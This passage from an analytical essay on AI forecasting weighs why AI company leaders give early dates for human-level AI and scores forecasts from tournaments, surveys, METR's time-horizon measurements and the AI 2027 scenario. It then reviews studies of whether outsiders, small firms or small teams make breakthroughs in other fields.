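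If private information explains the early dates, leaders should forecast best when the event is near and concerns their own systems. Their advantage should shrink for events several years away, because nobody has seen the models that will exist then. Their forecasts should sometimes be too late as well as too early. Once a model is released, other forecasters should move toward the leaders' dates, since they now have the same evidence.

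Other forecasts have moved toward the leaders' dates, but only part of the way. AI researchers brought their date for HLMI forward by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, yet LEAP's experts still gave 2050 for AGI in spring 2026. Seeing a model a few months before others do can't justify a date twenty years earlier. Leaders would need evidence about the rate of progress, for example that AI was already making their own research much faster.

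In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis gave an example of insiders judging a problem correctly. He said most people thought that predicting protein structures was at least 10 or 20 years away because there was too little data. His team thought existing techniques might be enough, and they were. He was, however, choosing an example that had worked. Insiders can also be too pessimistic. Hassabis recalled that when DeepMind's early system couldn't win a single point at the video game Pong, he wondered whether the company had started 10 or 20 years too soon.

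### Or do they gain from early dates?

The other explanation is that early dates are good for business. They help a company raise money and recruit people, who will accept shares more readily if they expect the company to transform the economy soon. When Brockman announced the AGI era, OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly hoping for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Walsh remarked that AGI still had meaning for a company that needed to "achieve" it to keep raising funds. In January 2025, when Altman said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism similarly argued that the claim suited a company that said it needed only more money and computing power to get there.

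Marcus makes the same argument about Musk, whose missed dates nearly all err in the direction that would raise his companies' share prices. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that his prediction was wrong, and Musk didn't respond. His silence is only weak evidence that he doubted the prediction. Someone who thought it more likely than not should expect to profit from an even bet, but a million dollars is trivial to Musk.

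Contracts created a different incentive. In January 2025, The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* described an exclusive arrangement that tied OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to choose an easy definition. Microsoft reportedly used a much harder one, a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, at a time when OpenAI was losing money. Such an agreement can explain why a company would want to declare AGI early, but not why it would forecast an early date years in advance.

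If commercial interest drives the dates, nearly all the errors should be in the same direction. Leaders should postpone missed dates with little explanation, loosen their definitions of human-level AI as deadlines approach, and make most of their bold statements around the time they are raising money. They should be no more accurate about their own systems than about anything else, because they are not really trying to be accurate.

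The timing of some announcements is consistent with a commercial motive. Altman announced the targets for an AI intern and an AI researcher on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Gizmodo notes that he called AGI "not a super useful term" when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress, and that the company went back to using the term when it had a model to promote. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in 2026, and its date was later than it had been the year before.

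Leaders have also said things that don't obviously help them. In January 2025 Altman asked excited followers to lower their expectations after rumours spread that OpenAI was close to superintelligence. In December 2026 he called for governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and admitted that this was hard for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid sounding like propagandists, and that too much "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments, was bad for the soul. These statements are some evidence of candour, but not strong evidence, because warning that a product may be too powerful also implies that it is powerful.

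The graded predictions partly support each explanation. Leaders did well on the forecasts closest to their own laboratories' research, and OpenAI predicted significant discoveries later than they came, which is hard to explain as salesmanship. Todd's wider comparison, in which company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, also suggests that they know something. But the successful predictions were mostly modest or loosely worded. The prediction of "very small discoveries" could hardly have failed, and OpenAI never said what its intern had to do. Musk and Amodei made the two boldest claims with deadlines, and both deadlines were too early. Musk has kept moving his date back while still sounding certain, which looks much more like the pattern expected from commercial interest, though a persistent optimist with nothing to sell would have the same record.

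Amodei's miss is harder to explain by a lack of information, because few people were better placed to know how much code AI was writing. Zuckerberg made his prediction about seven weeks later, with similar access to his own company's figures. He chose a lower threshold and allowed about three times as long, and he was probably right. Anthropic sells AI to programmers, while Zuckerberg was talking about agents that Meta was building for its own use. But Anthropic's staff were also unusually heavy users of their own product, and Amodei may have expected everyone else to catch up faster than they did.

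## Short-range forecasts that can already be scored

Company leaders choose what to predict and how loosely to word it. Since 2022, several organisations have avoided this problem by asking many people the same questions, requiring numerical answers, and later comparing those answers with what happened. Most of the questions concern test scores and revenue, at most a few years ahead. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, but some groups missed by much more than others, and one well-known small group overestimated it.

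### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and asked 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons to answer 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

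| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress than the experts did. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

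Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The climate questions help explain why the experts lost their advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

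Neither group's forecasters individually did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

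### The AI 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a group with a newsletter about AI, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and already expected a great deal from AI; half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

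| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
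| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Where the table gives two starting figures, the second includes the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which AI Digest added several weeks after the survey opened. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than a jump from 2% to 40% suggests, because people who answered after that only had to predict the rise from 24%.

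Forecasts were too high for some tests and too low for others. Some people had argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise quickly because companies trained their models to do well on it. Epoch AI agreed, and couldn't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. Many expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, because these would suggest that a model could carry out attacks.

The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Respondents were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they expected about half the revenue that the companies earned. The starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI estimates that the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew nearly fivefold.

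### METR's time horizon

A test stops being useful once models score close to 100%. METR's time horizon avoids this problem as long as METR can keep finding harder tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. The length of a task is the time a human needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in minutes.

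Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). If b were 1, for example, a model with an 80% horizon of three hours would have a 50% horizon of twelve. Anyone quoting a horizon therefore has to give the success rate, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does by plotting both.

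The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Later estimates of the growth rate were higher. An online essay also called *METR Time Horizons* put the newer doubling time at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

That difference is enough to account for the forecasts that LEAP's panelists made in spring 2026. The best 80% horizon when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months of the year remained. Doubling every seven months and every four months would have given, by the end of December,

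1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours and 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours.

The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. These forecasts fit the old trend, whether or not the respondents extrapolated from it. Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd, who sits on the panel, had predicted 6 hours, close to the newer trend.

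Todd's own earlier forecasts had been too slow for a similar reason. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also came to think he had misread test scores by expecting them to rise in equal steps. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% will next reach 8%, not 6%.

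### Mathematics in 2026

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists forecast lower scores. The actual score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers, who answered some months before the panel, had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The panel did much worse than the readers on this question, even though it had more evidence, more experience and well-known experts.

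In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem. The seven Millennium Prize problems were chosen in 2000 for their importance and difficulty. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, AI took 21 months instead of the predicted 29 years, a delay ratio of 0.06.

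Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions that somebody has already solved, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

A single mistake about mathematics could explain all these misses, so they don't count as independent failures. But the mistake was serious, because the need for new ideas was a common reason for expecting human-level AI to take decades.

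### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario included many numbers that the group could check against actual events.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which corresponds to a delay ratio of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. By July, with more data, their estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

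The predictions varied a lot in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The largest valuation of an AI company reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is graded. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade of what the group told readers in 2025, because they saw the graph.

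The authors also graded themselves and had to decide how to combine the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they reported but considered less informative. Their preference for the method that gave lower scores is some reason to trust the grade.

*AI 2027* is also awkward to score because it is a scenario. It described the path its authors thought most likely, and in a forecast with a long tail of later dates, the most likely date comes before the median. They should therefore have expected events to run somewhat later than the story.

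### Later, then earlier

The authors' median dates became later than the scenario's, then moved earlier again. Their 2026 forecasts were mostly for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
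| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. In a simple extrapolation, about a third of his shift therefore came from his judgement about the required horizon, and the rest came mostly from measurements.

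Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, so in August the group added another method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo's figures were a speed-up of 2 times now, 20 times for an automated coder, and a doubling every five months of the speed-up minus one (so that no help at all counts as zero). The time needed is

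5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the first figure, which is disputed. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times, and with that number the same formula gives 13 months, or autumn 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, after a METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. That study probably missed some of the benefit, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Starting from 1.04 gives 44 months, or spring 2030, about two and a half years later than starting from 4.

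### What METR found inside Anthropic

The group's largest revision came in November, less than three months later. It used a new milestone, the superhuman AI researcher described earlier, which is harder to reach than an automated coder because it covers research as well as programming. In August, even Kokotajlo, the boldest forecaster in the group, had given this milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November, the whole group thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

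The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

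Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Taking 80% of the measured increase of 0.9 gives the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4%. In the model runs that matched this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

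In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained why a factor of only 1.7 or 2 could move a forecast by more than a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If software normally supplies a share s of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times if the share is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra gives. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up software in proportion. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a software speed-up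 of 2 to 3 times, which gave 4 to 9 times for labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when progress is fast, which raised her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

If researchers already work ten times as fast, the AI they build next should speed them up further, and the cycle could repeat. This step leads to the forecast dates in 2027, but it has the least evidence behind it. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told its staff of early signs that this might change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

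The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, it would account for a factor of only about 1.3. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would explain the difference. The first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real.

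Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Lifland and colleagues therefore relied largely on METR's assessment when they changed their forecast. This was reasonable, since METR had seen the data and took no payment, but this large change rests on one report about one company, and the next report could reverse it.

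### Were company leaders the best forecasters?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He thought that anyone who expected what leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to eighteen months, a delay ratio of 1 to 3, would have done well.

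The order of the first two groups fits the 2022 tournament, where experts gave the AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The leaders' place in the order is less certain because they didn't answer the panel's questions. Todd instead compared numerical forecasts with remarks from interviews and speeches, many of which were too vague to be proved wrong. He also chose which forecasts to include, and his own were among those scored. He was open about his errors, reporting that both of his clear misses on LEAP were much too slow. But his conclusion that AI moved faster than nearly everyone thought is also a defence of an article he published in March 2025, which critics had dismissed as hype.

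AI Forecast Ledger appears to contradict Todd. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failed predictions came from Amodei, Musk and Altman. The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as an error. The ledger counts a prediction as wrong if the event misses the deadline by even a month, whereas Todd considers how late it was. By his standard, predicting that something will take six months when it takes fifteen is a small error, because many other people expected it to take years.

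The error grows with the length of the forecast. If an event takes three times as long as predicted, a six-month forecast is off by a year. If a laboratory head says in late 2026 that AGI is three years away, the same ratio means it could arrive as late as 2035. Nobody has checked whether the ratio holds for forecasts that long, since Todd's rule comes from much shorter predictions.

A larger problem is that the outcomes are correlated. When a better model comes out, its scores usually rise on many tests at once, and Epoch AI found that results on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey moved closely together. The tournament shows how much this matters. On the four AI results, experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave. If the four were independent, we could multiply those ratios:

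2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

If the four results were independent, the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If they all reflected a single fact, that language models improved quickly after 2022, they would count as only one question, and the ratio would be between 2 and 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably nearer the lower end.

Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look skilled when progress is fast. The same leaders might have looked foolish in a slower period, as OpenAI's founders did after forecasting in 2017 that they would solve robotics within three years. To separate skill from optimism, we would need forecasters who also correctly predicted where AI would be slow. Todd did a little of this when he predicted that the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, with no large effects on employment. He has been right so far, but most other forecasters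 predicted the same.

### From eighteen months to human-level AI

Recent results count against only some of the reasons for expecting human-level AI late. Forecasters who thought AI would take decades to do original mathematics have lost their main reason for a late date, but those who expected rapid gains on tests and think test scores are a poor guide to ordinary work have not. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, as an example of the second view. He expects human-level AI to take several decades. He and Lifland disagree less about future scores than about what high scores would mean.

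So far, people's accuracy on short-range questions has had little relation to their long-range views. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate over the year. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100.

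In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time horizon in November and warned that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential on some tasks, but that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

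Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is harder when the task is choosing a promising line of research, because the choice can't be checked or takes years to check. Nearly all the forecasts scored so far concern work that is easy to check, as forecasts with clear results tend to, so they may overstate how fast AI is approaching the rest of what people do. But until 2026 new mathematical ideas also seemed to require judgement, and forecasters who relied on the distinction between judgement and easily checked work seem to have been wrong by decades.

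The tournament's next questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and both will be below 0.01 if he doesn't.

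## How often outsiders make breakthroughs in other fields

Forecasting scores can show who has predicted AI well, but not who will build human-level AI. To judge who will build it, it helps to know how often newcomers have made important advances before established organisations. Researchers have been counting such cases in other fields since the 1950s. Their results seem to conflict, partly because each study defines an outsider differently. Some count people who invent alone, others small companies, newcomers to a market or scientists from another discipline.

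### Inventors working alone

In *The Sources of Invention* (1969), Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman examined case histories of 61 important twentieth-century inventions and attributed more than half to individuals, according to the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*. The individuals' inventions included air conditioning, the automatic transmission and Bakelite, an early plastic.

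They defined individual invention broadly. According to an article from FEE, an American free-market foundation, it covered people who did much of the pioneering work on their own behalf, often with little money or help. It also covered employees of institutions, such as universities, that left them free to follow their own ideas. A professor with a salary and a laboratory could therefore count as an individual inventor.

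"More than half" is also less surprising given how many individuals were inventing. Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* reports that individuals received more US patents than companies until the early 1930s, and nearly 50% of them through the 1950s. If individuals produced about half of all inventions, we would expect them to produce about half of the important ones. The comparison is rough because a patent holder and an "individual inventor" aren't quite the same, but it gives little reason to think that individuals were unusually good at making breakthroughs.

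### Small companies and large ones

Edwards and Gordon (1984) counted 8,074 innovations in 362 industries in *Characterization of Innovations Introduced on the U.S. Market in 1982*, a report for the US Small Business Administration. Small firms had produced 2.4 times as many innovations per employee as large firms.

*Innovation in Large and Small Firms* (Acs and Audretsch, 1988) also counted innovations directly, and compared industries. Industries dominated by a few firms had fewer innovations, but industries where large firms made up a bigger share had more. So large firms did not seem to hold an industry back, as long as they had competition. Even this result is hard to interpret, because small firms may originate innovations that large firms then take up, as Jewkes and colleagues had warned in a chapter called *Research in the Industrial Corporation*. In that case, an industry's total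 is little evidence of who had the ideas.

The small firms' advantage also depends on what researchers count. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Small Business Innovation Measured by Patenting Activity* (2022) found that, among companies that did research and development in 2016, those with fewer than 500 employees received 2.7 patents per thousand employees and larger ones received 3. But companies with five to nine employees received over 50% more patents per employee than any category of large company.

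Small firms may also do more research per employee. ITIF's *Large firms actually are good innovation too* (2016) describes a study in which Knott and Vieregger estimated that a company with 10% more employees does only 7.2% more research and development. They also found that research was slightly more productive in companies with higher revenue. A small firm could therefore produce more innovations per employee without being better at research.

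A much larger figure comes from CHI, a company that analysed patents. *Small Firms*, a chapter in *The Small Business Economy*, reports CHI's finding that small patenting firms were roughly 13 times as innovative per employee as large ones. However, CHI examined only firms that had received at least 15 patents in five years, or three a year. If "small" means fewer than 500 employees, every small firm in the sample had more than

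3 / 0.5 = 6 patents per thousand employees each year,

over twice the average for small research-performing firms in 2016. A company with 50,000 employees could qualify with 0.06. The cut-off removed ordinary small firms from the comparison but kept ordinary large ones.

### New products before and after the Second World War

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the common belief that established companies rarely introduce radical products. They studied 49 categories of consumer durables and office products, such as cameras, washing machines and copiers, each with sales of over a million units in 1994. They defined an incumbent as a company that made or sold the previous generation of the product, and the innovator as whoever first sold the new one, even if somebody else had invented it.

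Three experts rated each product for how much its technology differed from what came before and how much more it offered customers. Of the 64 products with reliable records, 53 scored high enough on both to count as radical.

| Who first sold the radical product | Before the war | After the war |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers to the market | 73% | 26% |
| Incumbents | 27% | 74% |
| Small and medium firms (fewer than 2,500 employees) | 83% | 26% |
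| Large firms | 17% | 74% |

Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons for the reversal. Products became more complex, so developing them took more money and technical skill. Large companies also reorganised into divisions with their own budgets, and some divisions had nothing to lose if a new product replaced an old one.

The samples are small, as the published percentages imply 30 products from before the war and 23 from after it. The 74% therefore represents 17 products, and reclassifying six of them would turn the incumbents' majority into a minority. Some classifications are also debatable. Chester Carlson developed the idea for dry photocopying and built a primitive prototype, which several large companies turned down. The Haloid company, later renamed Xerox, then helped pay for its development and sold the first dry copier. Carlson fits the definition of an individual inventor in *The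 Sources of Invention*, but Chandy and Tellis count the copier as an incumbent's innovation because Haloid already made photographic copiers.

Both classifications are reasonable, since the first concerns who had the idea and the second who turned it into a product. The second is more relevant to the question of who will *build* human-level AI.

### How established organisations miss things

Kodak was one of the companies that turned down dry photocopying. Haloid's managers had learned of it from a bulletin that Kodak published, so Kodak didn't lack information. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for mistakes like this, apart from the obvious one that a company profiting from an old product has less reason to replace it.

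In a 1986 study of American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson found that new firms usually introduced the advances that made an industry's existing skills useless, while existing firms usually introduced those that built on them. For example, a mechanical watchmaker has decades of practice cutting tiny gears, but a quartz watch keeps time with a vibrating crystal and a circuit. Most of the watchmaker's knowledge is no help there, and a newcomer who understands electronics starts ahead. If the advance is a better alloy for the gears, the established watchmaker has the advantage.

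In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described why established firms can struggle when the parts of a product stay much the same but fit together in a new way. A company that has made one design for years organises its departments around the parts of that design, and its engineers learn which questions they can safely ignore. When the arrangement changes, they still understand every part, so they may not notice that they have anything to learn. Henderson and Clark studied the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips, where leading firms repeatedly lost their position in this way. Chandy and Tellis cite research showing a similar pattern in computer disk drives, where newcomers to the market introduced every change to a smaller disk.

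This mechanism favours the incumbent when one part of a product improves but the arrangement of the parts stays the same, because the established company already knows where the better part goes and what else it will affect. Incumbents also have an advantage when a product takes a long time to become popular. Sales of products introduced before the war took an average of 17.7 years to take off, and few small companies can survive that long without profits.

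Neither mechanism makes failure inevitable. A large company can reduce the risk of losing to outsiders by letting some of its own staff work like outsiders. In 1969 Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, sold the first quartz watch with hands, which two of its divisions had competed to develop in separate research departments. General Electric dominated the market for ordinary light bulbs when it introduced the fluorescent lamp, after decades of funding basic research.

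### Small teams and disruptive research

The largest study often quoted in favour of outsiders is about team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published a later version in 2019. They measured whether later researchers cited a paper instead of the work it had built on, or together with it. The disruption index is

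D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for one that completely replaces it. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, then D is 4 / 20 = 0.2.

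Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Single-author papers were 72% more likely than five-author papers to be among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic. But small teams with grants from leading government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. The pattern also did not hold consistently in computing and engineering, perhaps because the data left out conference papers, which are very important in those fields.

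Critics object that the index depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose the paper in the example had listed a few more. Two of the six papers that cited it alone might also cite one of the added references, so F would fall to 4 and B would rise to 4. D would then be zero, although the paper's influence would be the same. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that larger teams list more references. They randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar numbers, then recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size.

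They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It separated prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index did, and it also rose with team size.

Two of the old index's defenders had already argued that the original result survives corrections for the number of references. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, added that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to be recognised, so counting only five years of citations can hide their advantage. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, then replied to Huang and Xie directly. They showed that the new index can hardly give a famous paper a low score. If 1,000 later papers cite it, and one of its references has only 100 citations, the score against that reference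 is at least

(1,000 − 2 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.8,

even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper. Most papers have many little-cited references, which pull the average up. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work, the new one classed 106 as disruptive.

This is a serious flaw in the new index, but it doesn't affect the experiment with deleted references, which used the old index. Lin and colleagues did compare papers with equal numbers of references, and found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. This doesn't quite show that small teams produce more of the highly disruptive work. The dispute is unresolved, and the 2019 result is no longer safe to quote without mentioning it.

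Small teams aren't necessarily outsiders, even if they are more disruptive. Three researchers at a giant company count as a small team, and a start-up whose forty employees all sign a paper counts as a large one.

### Scientists from other fields

*Big and Small* (2010) describes the astronomer Martin Harwit's finding that people trained outside astronomy were more likely to find new astronomical phenomena. Most important discoveries came within about five years of a new technical capability, often from people who had built their own instruments. Outsiders may have done well because they brought new equipment rather than because they knew little astronomy.

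Open contests allow a more direct test, because their records include people who fail as well as those who succeed. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009), Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive after their own researchers had failed to solve them. Outside scientists solved 49, or 29.5%. In one case, a protein crystallographer used methods that were routine in her field to explain a toxicology result that a company's specialists couldn't.

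Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far each problem was from their expertise, on a scale of 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by about 3.3%. The effect is small and only marginally significant, and the survey included just 39 winners. People also chose their own problems, so those without useful ideas probably didn't enter. Most winners adapted existing solutions, and most of the people surveyed were highly trained, with 65% holding doctorates.

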